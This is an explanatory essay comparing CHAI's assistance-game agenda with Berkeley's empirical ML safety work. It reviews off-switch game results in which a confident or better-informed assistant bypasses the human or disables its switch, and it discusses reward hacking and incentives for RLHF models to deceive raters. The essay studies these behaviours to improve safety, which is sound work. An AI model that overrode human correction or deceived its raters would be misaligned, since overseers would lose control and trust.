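# How Berkeley's empirical machine learning safety groups differ in agenda from the Center for Human-Compatible AI

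## The two research programmes and what each says it is for

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse, and how to prevent it. The University of California, Berkeley has two strands of this research. One is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Its researchers think the problem starts with how the field defines its task, and they want to rebuild AI around machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The other strand consists of work by the groups of Berkeley professors Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, and work that Dan Hendrycks led as their doctoral student. These researchers mostly take the kinds of machine learning systems engineers already build and study how they fail on unfamiliar inputs,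 under attack, or when pursuing a badly chosen goal. The name "the empirical groups" is used here for convenience, as the second strand has no common organisation or charter.

The two programmes overlap. Steinhardt's survey of the field discusses at length how to learn what people want and how to act cautiously when that is unclear, which are CHAI's central themes. CHAI invited posters on interpretability (explaining what a trained network computes) and on guardrails for language models to its 2026 workshop. Both Steinhardt and Song are CHAI affiliates. Much of the difference lies in where each side starts and how much weight it gives to problems that both recognise.

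### People and institutions

Berkeley launched the centre in late August 2016, and CHAI's announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August. TerraSwarm, a research programme that funded some of Pieter Abbeel's other work, listed the founding team in *PI Pieter Abbeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell's Berkeley colleagues on the team were Abbeel, who works on robot learning, Anca Dragan, who studies how robots and people interact, and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan. Conn (2016) wrote *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and reported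 that the centre planned to train AI systems and robots to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming. Much of CHAI's theory is about one person and one robot working out what the person wants, which is unsurprising given the roboticists and cognitive scientist on the founding team.

The centre has stayed small. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and five staff. In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* listed ten faculty and 21 graduate students. Griffiths has moved to Princeton but remains on the faculty list, and Halpern is no longer on it. The newer names include Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, Berkeley computer scientists who work on health, inequality and public policy.

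The same list includes Hendrycks as an alumnus who was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022 and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Song's entry describes a career in computer security, of which machine learning is one part alongside software, networks, cryptography and blockchains. Steinhardt holds posts in statistics and computer science. His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

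CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), which Dragan helped to found. Steinhardt belongs to BAIR too, and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, is also BAIR's head of strategic outreach.

### Some machine learning terms

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number, its reward. A reward function R specifies that number for every situation s and action a. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

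E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. R has to capture everything the designers care about, because the agent has no other basis for choosing between outcomes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can collect the full reward by switching off its vision. Behaviour that scores well on the specified reward but badly on the intended one is called reward hacking.

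Inverse reinforcement learning takes someone's behaviour as given and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. Usually more than one fits. A driver who brakes at a yellow light may value safety, fear a fine, or know that the junction has a camera.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also learns a reward from people, but from their judgements of a model's outputs. People rate or compare the outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. AI companies use RLHF to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Both methods depend on a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's choices or ratings reflect their preferences.

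Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Amodei and colleagues want a system to often perform well despite this shift, and to detect when it is performing badly. Detection matters because a failing system tends to give no sign of it. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes many errors on noisy ones, often with high confidence.

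### CHAI's agenda: change the definition of the task

CHAI's aim, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems." A system is provably beneficial when it can be proved from stated assumptions to benefit people, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions.

The argument for this aim is that AI research tries to build machines that succeed at their objectives, and in the long run such machines will probably outdo people at a wide range of them. People cannot predict the solutions that a more capable machine will find, and some of those solutions may do irreversible damage. CHAI calls this the problem of control and proposes to ensure that such an outcome cannot arise, which is a much stronger ambition than making it less likely. Because what benefits people depends on facts about people, the centre treats social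 science as part of its work.

Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build a machine to pursue a fixed objective that they assume they know completely and correctly. His everyday example is the software that selects social media posts and videos to maximise users' engagement. He claims, without citing a measurement, that this has pushed people towards extremes and eroded civility, so the example illustrates his worry but does not establish how large the effect is. His general point does not depend on social media. If the objective leaves something out, a machine that pursues it more competently may only make matters worse.

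The replacement that CHAI proposes rests on three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is evidence about them.

The machine has no fixed objective, and it keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it runs. According to Russell, machines built this way act cautiously, defer to people, allow themselves to be switched off and are, "under some conditions", provably beneficial. CHAI's researchers usually formalise the principles as an assistance game, in which human and machine share one payoff.

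Russell also calls the new model strictly more general than the old one. A machine that is certain of its objective is the special case in which the probability distribution over possible objectives puts all its weight on one candidate. The general case is harder because the machine has to reason about many candidates at once, and about the people whose behaviour is supposed to tell them apart. In 2022 Russell described the work as in "only the first phase" of becoming a practical framework.

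CHAI also aims to persuade other researchers, because most of the world's AI research follows the standard model and a better foundation would protect no one if nobody adopted it. CHAI has therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, and Russell has included the principles in the revised edition of his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,300 universities use. The field has not yet changed course, by CHAI's own account. Its *Our Research* still describes current AI as maximising some proxy for value, whether clicks, dollars or correct predictions, and still speaks of "re-founding" the field.

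That page also mentions experiments alongside theory, and CHAI does both. Russell's 2022 list of its topics included misspecified objectives, obedience, interpretability and the vulnerabilities of existing methods. Its members in 2026 include Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student who works on assistance games and adversarial robustness, and Ben Plaut, a research fellow who wants safety methods that have a theoretical grounding and that he can test on present systems. The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) listed provably beneficial AI first and "LLM safety and guardrails" second.

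### The empirical groups' agenda: three documents

The empirical groups have no mission statement. The nearest substitute is three papers that Steinhardt, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, names as his position papers on research agendas: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), *AI Alignment Research Overview* (2019) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They are an imperfect guide because Song co-wrote none of them and the first predates Steinhardt's time on the Berkeley faculty. He was then at Stanford, most of his co-authors were at Google Brain and OpenAI, and only Paul Christiano gave Berkeley as his affiliation.

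*Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, two months before CHAI's launch. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and they use a cleaning robot to illustrate each of the paper's five problems.

| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
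| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it cannot see through |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it cannot ask about every object |
| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes badly | Distribution shift | Use harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office |

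Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem. One would test agents in simulated environments with hidden traps that a careless agent would fall into but a clever one could foresee. Another would try to build a speech system that stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines with a misspecified goal, and Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios could lead to speculation without precision. They deliberately chose problems "ready for experimentation today", expecting these to grow in importance as systems improved.

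"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already includes CHAI's idea as one option among several. Its section on side effects mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for an assistance game, but judges that practical systems able to model people richly enough are a long way off. The section also suggests making an agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, which gives the agent a reason to leave things alone.

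Steinhardt wrote the 2019 overview on his own to survey the field, and warned that it did not describe his personal interests. It divides the work into four kinds. The technical alignment problem covers the conceptual obstacles to building systems whose actions move the world towards states that people want. Detecting failures in advance covers interpretability and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Methodological understanding means practical experience of which safety methods work, which Steinhardt thought the field badly lacked. System-building concerns how to assemble safe components when perhaps a hundred engineers are writing several hundred thousand lines of code.

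Steinhardt's account of the first category is the most useful for comparing the two programmes. He describes an agent with a value function U and beliefs P about the world, which chooses the action that maximises the expected value of U under P. The agent can go wrong because P is false or because U is not what people want. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs addresses errors in P. Generating good reward signals for situations that people find hard to judge, and learning the true reward from a flawed proxy, address errors in U. Acting conservatively is for cases where both are in doubt. CHAI's founding commitment, that a machine should hold a probability distribution over what people want, fits with the work on U, whereas Steinhardt gives errors in P equal weight.

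The third document widens the field again. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, define their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks." So the empirical groups' interest in present systems should not be mistaken for indifference to later ones. The paper has four headings:

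- **Robustness** is about withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring** is about noticing hazards: unusual inputs, misuse, overconfident predictions, hidden backdoors, and abilities that nobody knew a model had.
- **Alignment** concerns objectives that are hard to specify, hard to optimise or easy to game.
- **Systemic safety** turns machine learning on the surroundings in which people use AI, with cybersecurity and better forecasting for decision-makers as the examples.

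According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the 2016 paper mainly covers alignment and robustness, and the 2021 paper adds monitoring and systemic effects.

Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons for starting early. Competition tempts companies to cut corners, and the methods that make ordinary software safe do not carry over well to networks whose behaviour comes from learned weights. They also cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. This estimate supports Russell's position at least as much as theirs, since no design decision comes earlier than defining the system's objective. But they conclude that safety needs several layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another. Every layer has holes, and the hope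 is that the holes do not line up. On this view even a perfectly aligned objective would not be enough, because a rare event could still make the system misgeneralise and an intruder could still compromise the software it runs on.

CHAI's work has a small place in that scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two CHAI papers, both under alignment, which is one of four headings. They cite the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in discussing how to learn goals that are difficult to specify. The other paper, on when a robot will let a person switch it off, is cited for agents that account for their ignorance of the true objective. Russell, by contrast, reports a formal result that many of the settings other safety groups explore fit inside CHAI's assistance-game framework.

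## Value uncertainty and assistance games

Russell wrote his three principles for the people who design machines, and does not intend anyone to program them in directly. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he words them strictly: human preferences are the machine's "only" objective, it is "initially" uncertain about them, and behaviour is the "ultimate" source of information about them. The word "only" rules out any goal of the machine's own, including staying switched on. "Initially" allows the uncertainty to shrink as evidence comes in, which matters for the off-switch argument. In earlier conference slides, Russell (2017) wrote of human "values" and called behaviour the "best" source of information about them.

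Uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only if the machine can reduce it. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a guest wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot can learn nothing more, it should make coffee, as it would if it had a fixed objective that valued coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4. But if it can ask her, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9 and guessing only 0.6. A robot with the fixed, averaged objective would never ask, because no answer could change what it was trying to do. Russell therefore holds that his model differs from the standard one in the information about preferences that reaches the machine while it runs.

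### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal game. The paper starts from two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for the person. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective and letting the robot learn what that reward is. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes people act as efficiently as they would with nobody watching, so it doesn't allow for a person to explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is, or for a robot to ask what a button does.

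The game they proposed has the following parts. The right-hand column imagines a person and a robot cooking dinner together.

| Part | Definition | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states the world can be in | What is in the pans, the oven and the cupboards |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Chopping, stirring, pointing, asking, waiting |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Onions on a high heat will probably burn |
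| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only the human observes the true one, θ | Every set of tastes the person might have |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | How well the dinner suits this person |
| P₀ | A prior probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know | What people in general like to eat |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much less a later meal counts |

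The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. At each step, the players choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, although the robot does not observe its size. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over P₀.

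As play goes on, the robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | aᴴ, s) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, θ) · P(θ)

The first factor on the right is the human model, the robot's assumption about how someone with preferences θ would act in situation s. If that assumption is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong preferences. If the prior gives the true θ a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Russell reports a proof that a robot solving the game never makes the human worse off on average, but the proof depends on assumptions about which rewards the prior covers and how biased it is.

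### Why the best play includes teaching and asking

The human teaches and the robot asks because they share a reward, and both gain when the robot acts on better information. The definition doesn't require either behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

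A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is the better opening whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would have reason to choose it only at exactly 0.5. If a robot assumes that people give expert demonstrations, they therefore have a reason to stop giving them.

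Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task on a grid. The human steers the robot for the first half of the game, then the robot continues alone from a random position. In their illustration, an efficient demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while an instructive one visits both of the good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. Because an algorithm played the human, the results show that teaching helps when the human calculates well, but leave open whether real people teach this way.

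General methods for finding the best pair of policies can take doubly exponential time when two cooperating players both have private information. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. However, the number of actions in this POMDP grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

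The reduction also assumes that one planner chooses both policies in advance, but a real person can't be programmed to follow hers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses this with algorithms that let the human and the assistant each learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated interactions, without a central planner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games in which the human's first action identifies the goal, provided that she means it to teach and the robot interprets it that way. The rest of the game can then be solved exactly. They tried the method on a simple block-building task, but still describe the general problem as intractable for a robot that has to plan as it goes.

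### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the framework to shutdown. Even without a survival instinct, a machine can resist being turned off simply because it has a goal it cannot achieve while off. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot has three options:

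- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

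Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max{U, 0}]. Since max{U, 0} is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, and Δ is therefore never negative. Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision is a perfectly reliable test that carries no penalty.

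A simple example shows how much depends on that reliability. Let the action be worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, so acting at once yields 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Let the human make the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and waiting yields

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

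Waiting beats acting exactly when e is below 1 − p, and beats switching off exactly when e is below p.

| Chance the action is good (p) | Human error rate (e) | Act | Switch off | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 8.5 | Act |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −6 | 0 | −1 | Switch off |

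A robot that is 95% confident its action is what a person wants does better by overruling her if she is wrong one time in ten. As its confidence approaches 100%, the error rate it will tolerate falls to zero. This is awkward for CHAI, because learning from people's behaviour is supposed to make the machine more confident about what they want, which gives it less reason to defer. Overruling the person serves her interests if that confidence is justified, but if it is misplaced, the off switch fails in the situation people want one for.

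Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that deference should depend on the human's competence. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, should not offer the child a big red off switch. They model errors with the formula π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), under which people often choose wrongly when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is. A larger β means a more erratic person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

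Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how sharply the human's choice responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more responsive human favour waiting. The robot has less reason to wait when it strongly favours or opposes the action.

A designer could try to keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian estimate, and that extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only evidence about U. A robot with another source of evidence might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

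Later papers changed the rules of the off-switch game. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance first draws the value of the action, a standard way to model games in which one player is unsure of the payoffs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals a preference, from which the robot estimates her utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she is less than rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The third row of the table shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

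### When the machine knows something the human does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. They are a CHAI team that includes Russell, and their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and an AI assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of them. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

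| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows the version and the assistant knows the type of code. If the assistant always waits, a human on version 1.0 expects a payoff of −1 from letting it continue, so she stops it, while a human on version 2.0 expects 2 and lets it continue. The expected payoff is 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

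Under the only optimal pair of policies, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. In a quarter of all cases, it does something she would have stopped if she had known what it knew.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's information includes all of the assistant's, the assistant can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. If the assistant's information includes all of the human's, it never needs to defer. Between these cases, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best policy has the assistant act alone on one of the two types of code. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human makes fewer decisions. More communication can also reduce deference. Garber and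 colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one more possible message. If it can report everything it has observed, however, always waiting is again among the best policies.

These results still assume a single decision, a rational human and feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original off-switch result depends on the last assumption, and the ±10 example shows why. If p = 0.95 and the human never errs, waiting yields 9.5 and acting yields 9, so the robot acts without asking whenever asking would reduce the payoff by more than 0.5.

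In the file example, bypassing the human raises her expected payoff, so the assistant is still beneficial in the game's terms, but she loses control. This may be an acceptable trade for someone who trusts the model of their preferences, but it is a poor one for anyone who wants the off switch as insurance against that model being wrong. The most capable machines are also the most likely to know things that their users do not.

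### Assistance compared with learning a reward first

Most systems that learn from people, including those trained with RLHF, learn a reward and then optimise it. Shah and colleagues, including Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In Garber and colleagues' summary of the argument, assistance combines learning the reward and choosing actions in a single policy, so behaviour such as teaching and asking can emerge.

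A robot might have to pack a suitcase for someone who is going either to the beach or to the mountains and cannot answer questions until noon. If the robot must settle on a reward function before it acts, it will either wait or pack for the likelier trip. In an assistance game, it can plan around information it expects to receive later, so it can pack the passport and toothbrush, which both trips require, leave room for boots, and ask about the destination at noon. It also has no reason to ask about preferences that would not affect the packing.

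The advantage lasts only while the human stays involved. In their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot is working alone and can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise reward under the average θ. A good two-stage system can also follow that policy.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *AssistanceZero*, that RLHF gives a model an incentive to deceive raters, because it is rewarded for whatever they approve of. An assistant in an assistance game lacks this incentive because it does well only if the true θ is satisfied. But assistance games are much harder to solve, because the assistant has to plan over many possible rewards and training it requires a model that predicts how people will respond to its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work mostly used small grids and about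 ten or fewer possible rewards, for goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a task with goals as varied as those of real users but small enough for a university laboratory to train on. They built one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person has a plan for a house that the assistant cannot see, and both can place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with ten block types, counting air. A correct block action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. The plan is θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant can dig a foundation with little idea of the design, but it needs to know the details to add the final decorations.

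For training, a fixed human model replaced the person, which turned the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. The team first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant contributed 0 per cent of the house. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost it reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best modified version of PPO reached 7 per cent. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

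Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at Go and chess using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The search needs to know what each move leads to and how much reward it brings. An assistant knows neither, since both depend on a person whose plan it cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

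- a probability for each action the assistant might take next;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for every cell of the grid, a probability for each type of block that the finished house might have there;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

During the search, the program samples human actions from the network's predictions. It then scores each step by averaging over the houses that the person might have in mind:

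R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · P̂(θ | h′)

Here h is the history so far and h′ is the history after both actions. The network learns from the search's choices and each game's outcome, and guides the next round of searches.

With the same human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's block actions from 200 to 158. For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues switched to a human model that combined planning with imitation of real players, because models that assumed near-optimal people predicted real players poorly. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was modelled on how companies train language models. The pretraining assistant learned to predict human building actions from 10,000 simulated games. The supervised fine-tuning assistant had the same pretraining, then learned to imitate an expert human helper.

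| Assistant | House completed | Human block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the comparison leaves out RLHF, the method that assistance games are meant to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people would struggle to rate single actions in Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements and it is hard to judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The competing fine-tuning method also had little training data, because the expert helper appeared in only nine recorded games.

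Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, as it would remove similar blocks after a player removed one or two wrong ones.

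This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, and it came from a benchmark, baselines and a user study, the same tools the empirical groups use. It is weaker evidence about human values, because the participants could see a blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want, and the reward function measured it exactly.

### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how their method could train a language model. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task that someone might want done. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would not see the description, so it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. A coding assistant could be scored on tests partly hidden from the user,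 which would reward it for fixing bugs the user never notices.

The argument about deception is weaker in this setting. The assistant's reward in training is now the judge's verdict, so an assistant that can mislead the judge gains from doing so, as it would from misleading a rater. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the assistant would have less incentive to deceive, because the judge is as capable as the assistant and can see the task description.

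*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, a method that adapts the framework to existing language models. The paper defines a "conversational assistance game" in which the user's intent, θ, is a piece of natural language and the assistant can talk to the user or act in an outside environment. The assistant decides whether to ask a question by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do with an answer than without one, as in the coffee and tea example. For realism, the tests pair the assistant with a simulated user that differs from its internal model of the user.

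A language model trained in an assistance game might not reason like an ideal player of one. Training selects a network that scores well, and the network might do so by tracking several possible goals or by learning habits that happen to work in the training games. The evidence from AssistanceZero is mixed. The assistant became useless when Laidlaw and colleagues removed its memory, so it was relying on what the human had done earlier. But it performed just as well without the tree search, the part of the program that explicitly weighs possible goals. The theorems about deference describe optimal play, and a trained network may depart from it in situations unlike its training games.

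In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, the ability to bring about the changes that the user wants, without inferring rewards. Russell's essay derives similar behaviour from assistance games, in which a robot that knows nothing about someone's preferences will still act to widen that person's options. In a study, 18 participants preferred the empowering assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. Training requires only existing text and no human ratings. But an assistant trained this way may not hold any belief about θ, so the off-switch theorem does not guarantee that it will defer.

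## What happens when the machine's model of people is wrong

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, because their decisions tell it something it doesn't know. This argument for deference rests on three premises:

1. The person's true preferences are among those the machine considers possible.
2. Its human model is right, so it draws the correct lesson from what people do.
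3. It thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, it has no reason to wait.

The premises depend on each other. A machine that has ruled out the truth about what people want, or that misreads the evidence, can still become confident, and it then stops waiting for human input.

### Preferences the machine cannot represent

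CHAI's own researchers examined the first premise early on. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, θ, and the robot estimates them from her orders. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it expects to earn by using its own judgement:

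Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(human's order)]

With a correct model of people, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, it eventually does better, but only by disobeying.

A robot may disobey when it shouldn't if its list of features is incomplete. For example, a car might score routes only on speed and comfort. Route A is poor on both, route C is good on both, and route B is halfway between them on both. The owner orders B because it passes her mother's house. Any weighted sum of speed and comfort ranks A or C highest, unless all three routes tie, so the car cannot explain the order and will not follow it. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, but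 these robots still reached the full advantage over blindly obedient ones in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its model would have led it to follow each order if that order had been the first. A low rate suggests that features are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

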